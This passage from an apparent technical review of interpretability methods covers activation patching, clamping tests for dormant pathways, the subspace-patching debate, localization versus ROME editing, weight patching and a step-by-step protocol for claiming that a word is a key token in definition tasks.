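Here x is the input to a later MLP, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly larger than the highest value of u · x on the test prompts. The unit was therefore inactive on all normal prompts, but an intervention could activate it. Liu and Chen switched the planted pathways off to tell which successful interventions depended on them. The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after "The king from Paris said that".

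They compared distance with a clamping test, which reruns the intervention while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer. If much of the model's preference for the answer disappears, the answer depended on abnormal activity. A variant first moves the whole pattern of activity closer to natural patterns. The table shows how well each test identified the successes that depended on a planted pathway, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

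| Test | Neurons pushed outside their normal range | Each neuron in range, unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
| distance from the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| clamping each neuron | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| moving the pattern, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance from natural states was often worse than chance at telling genuine successes from those that used a planted pathway, because the planted-pathway successes tended to lie closer to natural states. Clamping works well when individual neurons take abnormal values, but neither version is reliable when each value is normal and only the combination is unusual.

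In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found no successful full patch whose result depended on neurons outside their normal range. Their full patches moved states between two natural prompts, as experiments that replace one word with another do, so the result is more reassuring for those experiments than for ones that add noise. Noise leaves the neighbouring words in a state that no prompt produces. The check missed at least 97% of the planted cases that involved only unusual combinations. It covered MLP neurons at the final position but not attention, which carries the information from a definition to the answer position.

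Applying the clamping test to definitions would take a lot of text. A neuron's normal range runs from its 0.1st to its 99.9th percentile, and estimating those limits for the answer "edge" alone would take well over a thousand prompts that lead to it. An easier check is to repeat the restoration with several kinds of corruption. If "boundary" brings back "edge" under noise but not when ordinary words replace the rest of the definition, the effect may depend on the noise.

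Changing the prompt phrase is another useful check, because an intervention can look harmless in one context and change the answer in another. Grant and colleagues show this in an extension of their small network. The network normally outputs class C only when a context signal is above 1.0, but after the intervention it did so above 0.75. They recommend reporting any divergence that could affect the output and repeating the intervention in different contexts. For definitions, a different context could be another phrase in place of "is often referred to as:".

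### Restoring one direction of a state

Instead of restoring an entire hidden state, an experimenter can restore only its value along one direction. This could show, for example, whether the state at "horse" encodes sex separately from species. If h_A and h_B are the states from two prompts and v is a direction of length 1, the patched state is

h_patched = h_B + (p_A − p_B) v

where p_A and p_B are the states' values along v. Researchers often find v by training it to produce the desired answer, a method known as distributed alignment search.

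*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that patching along a direction v can produce the right answer through a normally dormant pathway. For this to happen, v must combine two other directions. The activation along the first differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output, while the activation along the second could affect the output but is the same in both prompts. Patching along v uses the difference in the first to change the second.

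A network with three hidden numbers makes this concrete. For an input x, the hidden numbers are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Suppose we want to change the output from 1 to 5:

- Patching along the third number gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. This uses the number that normally carries the signal.
- Patching along an equal mixture of the first two gives (3, 2, 1), also with an output of 5. The first number has no effect on the output and the second is normally always zero, so the patch has created a new route.

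Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small on the John and Mary task. It appeared to encode the position of the names, but earlier work had found that the MLP layer containing it contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found examples in factual recall. They consider directions in the full hidden state less prone to the problem than directions inside an MLP.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the proposed test also rejects sound explanations. The test removes the part of the direction that cannot affect the next step, then patches along what remains. If the effect mostly disappears, the original direction counts as an illusion. In the three-number network, this gives:

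| Direction patched | Output, full direction | Output, remaining part | Output, remaining part rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| third number (sound) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| mixture of first and second (illusory) | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Wu and colleagues calculated the 1.8, which means that only a fifth of the intended change survives for the sound direction. Two fifths survives for the illusory direction, so it looks better by this measure. Patching along the rescaled direction gives 5 in both rows, so the rescaled test rejects neither direction and doesn't distinguish them in this network, although Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the false alarm worse. Their objection does hold for the test without rescaling.

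The clamping test does distinguish them. The mixture sets the second number to 2, but that number is zero for every natural input. Patching the third number keeps every number within its normal range.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The directions in MLP layers changed the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, although the model solves 91.6% of the original prompts. They take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had relied on how far the logit difference moved, but it can move substantially without changing the answer. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and see the phenomenon as a fact about how networks represent information.

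Liu and Chen's experiments show that the danger is real if a suitable pathway exists. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, trained directions depended mainly on those pathways for 81% to 100% of their successes. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural downstream activity during training reduced this share from nearly all to below 5%.

It is less clear how often models have such pathways without anyone planting them. Liu and Chen excluded the main genuine signal and trained new directions in unmodified models. They found no suspicious successes in GPT-2 or the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of the successes on the "is" or "are" task depended on neurons outside their normal range. They call these successes candidates because nobody knows which mechanism the unmodified model uses.

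This problem doesn't apply to ordinary restoration maps, which don't involve a trained direction. If a study of definitions uses examples about horses to train a direction for sex, it should test whether the same direction turns "hen" into "rooster". It should also restore the entire component. If restoring the direction has a strong effect but restoring the entire component has none, the component may contain two signals that normally cancel, or the patch may have activated a dormant pathway. Makelov and colleagues consider it implausible that cancelling signals are common enough to explain their results, but restoring the whole component can't show which explanation is right, because it changes both signals together.

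### Where to edit and where a signal begins

A strong effect at an MLP layer may suggest that the layer stores the link between a definition and its target word. If so, changing that layer's weights should be the best way to change the answer. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly.

For each fact, they used ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They measured the result as

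rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

where P is the probability of the false answer. They compared this with the largest normalised recovery at any token when they restored a window of five MLP outputs around the same layer.

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the tracing effect and the rewrite score had a correlation of −0.13. The correlation was close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

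These figures partly reflect ROME's high scores. Its average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within most layers for tracing to explain. However, the result also held for other editing methods, including ordinary further training of selected layers. Across all methods and tasks, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain than with ROME, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

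Hase and colleagues also changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely. They tried to erase the correct fact, to strengthen it, and to make the model give the correct answer despite noise on the subject. The relation was clearest in the last task, which uses the same noisy input as tracing, but even there tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation.

They don't conclude that tracing is wrong. Tracing identifies where a state carries information about the answer during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can override that information. Many layers may be able to store a fact even if only some do. Makelov and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that a ROME edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer that never contained the fact.

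For definitions, we therefore can't use the strong MLP windows around layers 17 to 19 in GPT-J to decide where to edit the model. A successful edit also wouldn't prove that the concept was stored there. In Wang, Mao and colleagues' *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024), ROME made GPT-J produce a new definition after prompts such as "The definition of publisher is" with 99% accuracy. But the model's judgements about which things belong to the edited concept changed in only 14% of cases, after subtracting changes in the opposite direction.

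A layer can also have a strong restoration effect because it collects signals that earlier layers produced. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, try to find the source by replacing weights instead of hidden states. They take a base model and a version of it with further training, give both the same input, and copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from the trained model into the base model. The effect of component c is

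E(c) = average of [F(base with c replaced) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

F measures how closely an internal state matches the pattern that appears when the trained model receives an instruction. A score of 1 means this component's new weights are enough to recreate the pattern.

In tests on instruction following, Sun and colleagues found candidate sources in early layers. Attention heads in the middle layers then combined the signal and passed it on, and later components used it to produce the response. A restoration map could show strong effects in all three groups. Replacing weights is better at distinguishing the sources from components that only pass the signal on.

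Aljaafari and colleagues have the two models this method needs, the original GPT-J and the one they trained on definitions. Copying the learned corrections one layer at a time would show which of them improve the model at the reverse dictionary task. It would not show where GPT-J originally stored the word "edge", because both models contain that knowledge. Sun and colleagues state the same limit, since their sources are relative to the difference between two models.

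### Several explanations for the same results

Even a large set of correct interventions may fit more than one explanation. Grant and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, who argue that under certain assumptions, one can match any proposed algorithm to a neural network. The main assumption is that the function that translates hidden states into the algorithm's variables can be complicated enough. Such a function can compute most of the algorithm itself, so we would learn little about the network from a perfect match.

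Ordinary restoration uses no translation function, so this result doesn't apply to it directly. The more basic difficulty remains. Consider two accounts of how a model answers the four definitions that combine "female" or "male" with "horse" or "chicken":

| | First step for "a female horse" | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| category first | collect "mare" and "stallion" | choose the female one |
| sex first | collect "mare" and "hen" | choose the horse |

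Both accounts predict "mare", and both predict the correct answer after we replace either word. Testing more input words in the same way would not distinguish the accounts. They differ in which words should become more probable halfway through, so we would have to examine an intermediate state. For example, we could insert that state into a neutral prompt and see whether "stallion" or "hen" becomes more probable along with "mare". If both do, the model may be doing what both accounts describe.

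Two descriptions of the same calculation in a network can also both be correct. Wu and colleagues give the example of x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways. An experimenter who claims that a model uses one method should therefore name at least one alternative and describe an intervention for which the predictions differ. If no such intervention is available, the experimenter should report both explanations with the results.

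### Scoring sets instead of single parts

Restoring parts one at a time ranks them, but the top few need not form the best group. Li, Khargonekar and Shen tested this on the attention heads of Pythia-410M in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026). Their prompts contained 200 symbols, each B or C, and asked for one of two unrelated words, such as "various" or "successful", neither of which was correct. The researchers measured how much the model's preference between the words changed when the number of B symbols rose from 50 to 150.

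They scored each set of heads in two ways:

removal = 1 − |change left after deleting the heads' outputs| / |original change|

recovery = 1 − |original change − change produced by patching| / |original change|

To measure recovery, they replaced the heads' outputs with average outputs from prompts with the other number of B symbols, then averaged the scores for both directions. This formula also penalises a patch that changes the preference too much. The search then added one head at a time, up to 12, each time choosing the head that most improved the two scores together.

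The table compares these sets with sets of the same size made up of the heads that have the strongest individual recovery. The last two columns show the sum of removal and recovery, which has a maximum of 2.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Joint search | Ranking by single heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| all B first | 1 | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| all C first | 12 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| alternating | 3 | 1.83 | 1.70 |
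| random | about 7 | 1.69 | 1.52 |

Ranking heads individually and searching for them jointly perform almost equally when choosing one head, as we would expect. With several heads, the joint search does moderately better (8% to 11%), so individual ranking is a good start in this task. Randomly chosen heads from the same layers had removal and recovery scores below 0.1, so disturbing arbitrary heads doesn't explain the results.

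Li and colleagues point out that strong recovery doesn't prove the selected heads could do the task alone, because the rest of the model still runs during the test. Their prompts are also very unlike definitions, although some of the findings held for language. Deleting eight heads selected using symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points on a task with written reports, compared with 0.8 points for random heads.

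The same two scores can be applied to the words of a definition. In the "wristwatch" example, the model needs "wrist" and either "timepiece" or "shows the time". If a set either brings back the whole answer or nothing, the scores are:

| Set of words | Recovery when only these are intact | Loss when only these are removed |
|---|---|---|
| timepiece | 0 | 0 |
| wrist | 0 | 1 |
| timepiece, shows the time | 0 | 1 |
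| wrist, timepiece | 1 | 1 |
| wrist, shows the time | 1 | 1 |

Two pairs have perfect scores, so a joint score doesn't always identify a single best set. An experimenter who stops at the first perfect pair would miss the other. "Wrist" is in both pairs, so it is the strongest candidate for a key token, even though restoring it alone does nothing.

### A protocol for claiming a key token

No single test rules out all of these failures, but we can run most of the necessary tests at the input. The following steps would support a claim such as "'boundary' is a key token for 'edge' in this model".

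1. **Fix the rules.** Choose the score, the acceptable answers, the corruption and the minimum effect before looking at any map. Set aside some of the definitions for the last step.

2. **Replace the word in the text.** Try at least ten substitutes of the same length in tokens, some related to the original and some unrelated. If none of them makes "edge" less probable, the model can do without the word in this definition. Several substitutes are necessary because a single one might happen to suggest "edge" or strongly suggest another answer.

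3. **Restore and remove it.** Keep the word intact while ordinary words replace the rest of the definition, then do the reverse. Treat all the tokens of a word as one unit. Report both results, and their difference in log-odds as a sign of interaction.

4. **Test pairs.** Repeat step 3 for every pair of content words, and for larger sets if no pair recovers much of the answer. For nine words with ten substitutes each, single words and pairs take 900 runs.

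5. **Reorder and paraphrase.** Compare "a female horse" with "a horse that is female", and replace the candidate with a synonym. An effect that belongs to the word's meaning should survive both changes at the input. Include the paraphrases that the model fails on, since leaving them out makes the effect look more stable than it is.

6. **Compare it with similar words.** Match the candidate with randomly chosen words that have the same role, a similar place in the definition and the same number of tokens. A claim about "boundary" needs a larger effect than category terms usually have. A claim about category terms in general needs a comparison with distinguishing terms that are matched in the same way.

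7. **Report the variation.** Give the spread of effects over definitions as well as the average. Suppose category terms have a larger effect than their matched words in 130 of 200 definitions. That is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 58% to 72%. The result supports a general tendency, but it also means that the rule fails in about a third of the definitions.

8. **Confirm it on new material.** The word with the largest measured effect has often benefited from chance. If nine words have the same true effect and each measurement has a random error of 0.05, the highest of the nine will be about 0.07 too high on average. For a general claim, test the rule on the definitions set aside in step 1. For a claim about one definition, measure the chosen word again with new substitutes and paraphrases.

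The last step should include at least one other model family. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models from 14 families with two methods derived from activation patching. Both methods condense examples of a task into one vector and insert it into a new run. Results varied widely, and many models showed no improvement. Earlier researchers had found that about ten attention heads were enough to build such a vector in GPT-J, but this number did not suit all the other models. A token identified as key in tests on GPT-J alone may likewise not be key in other models.
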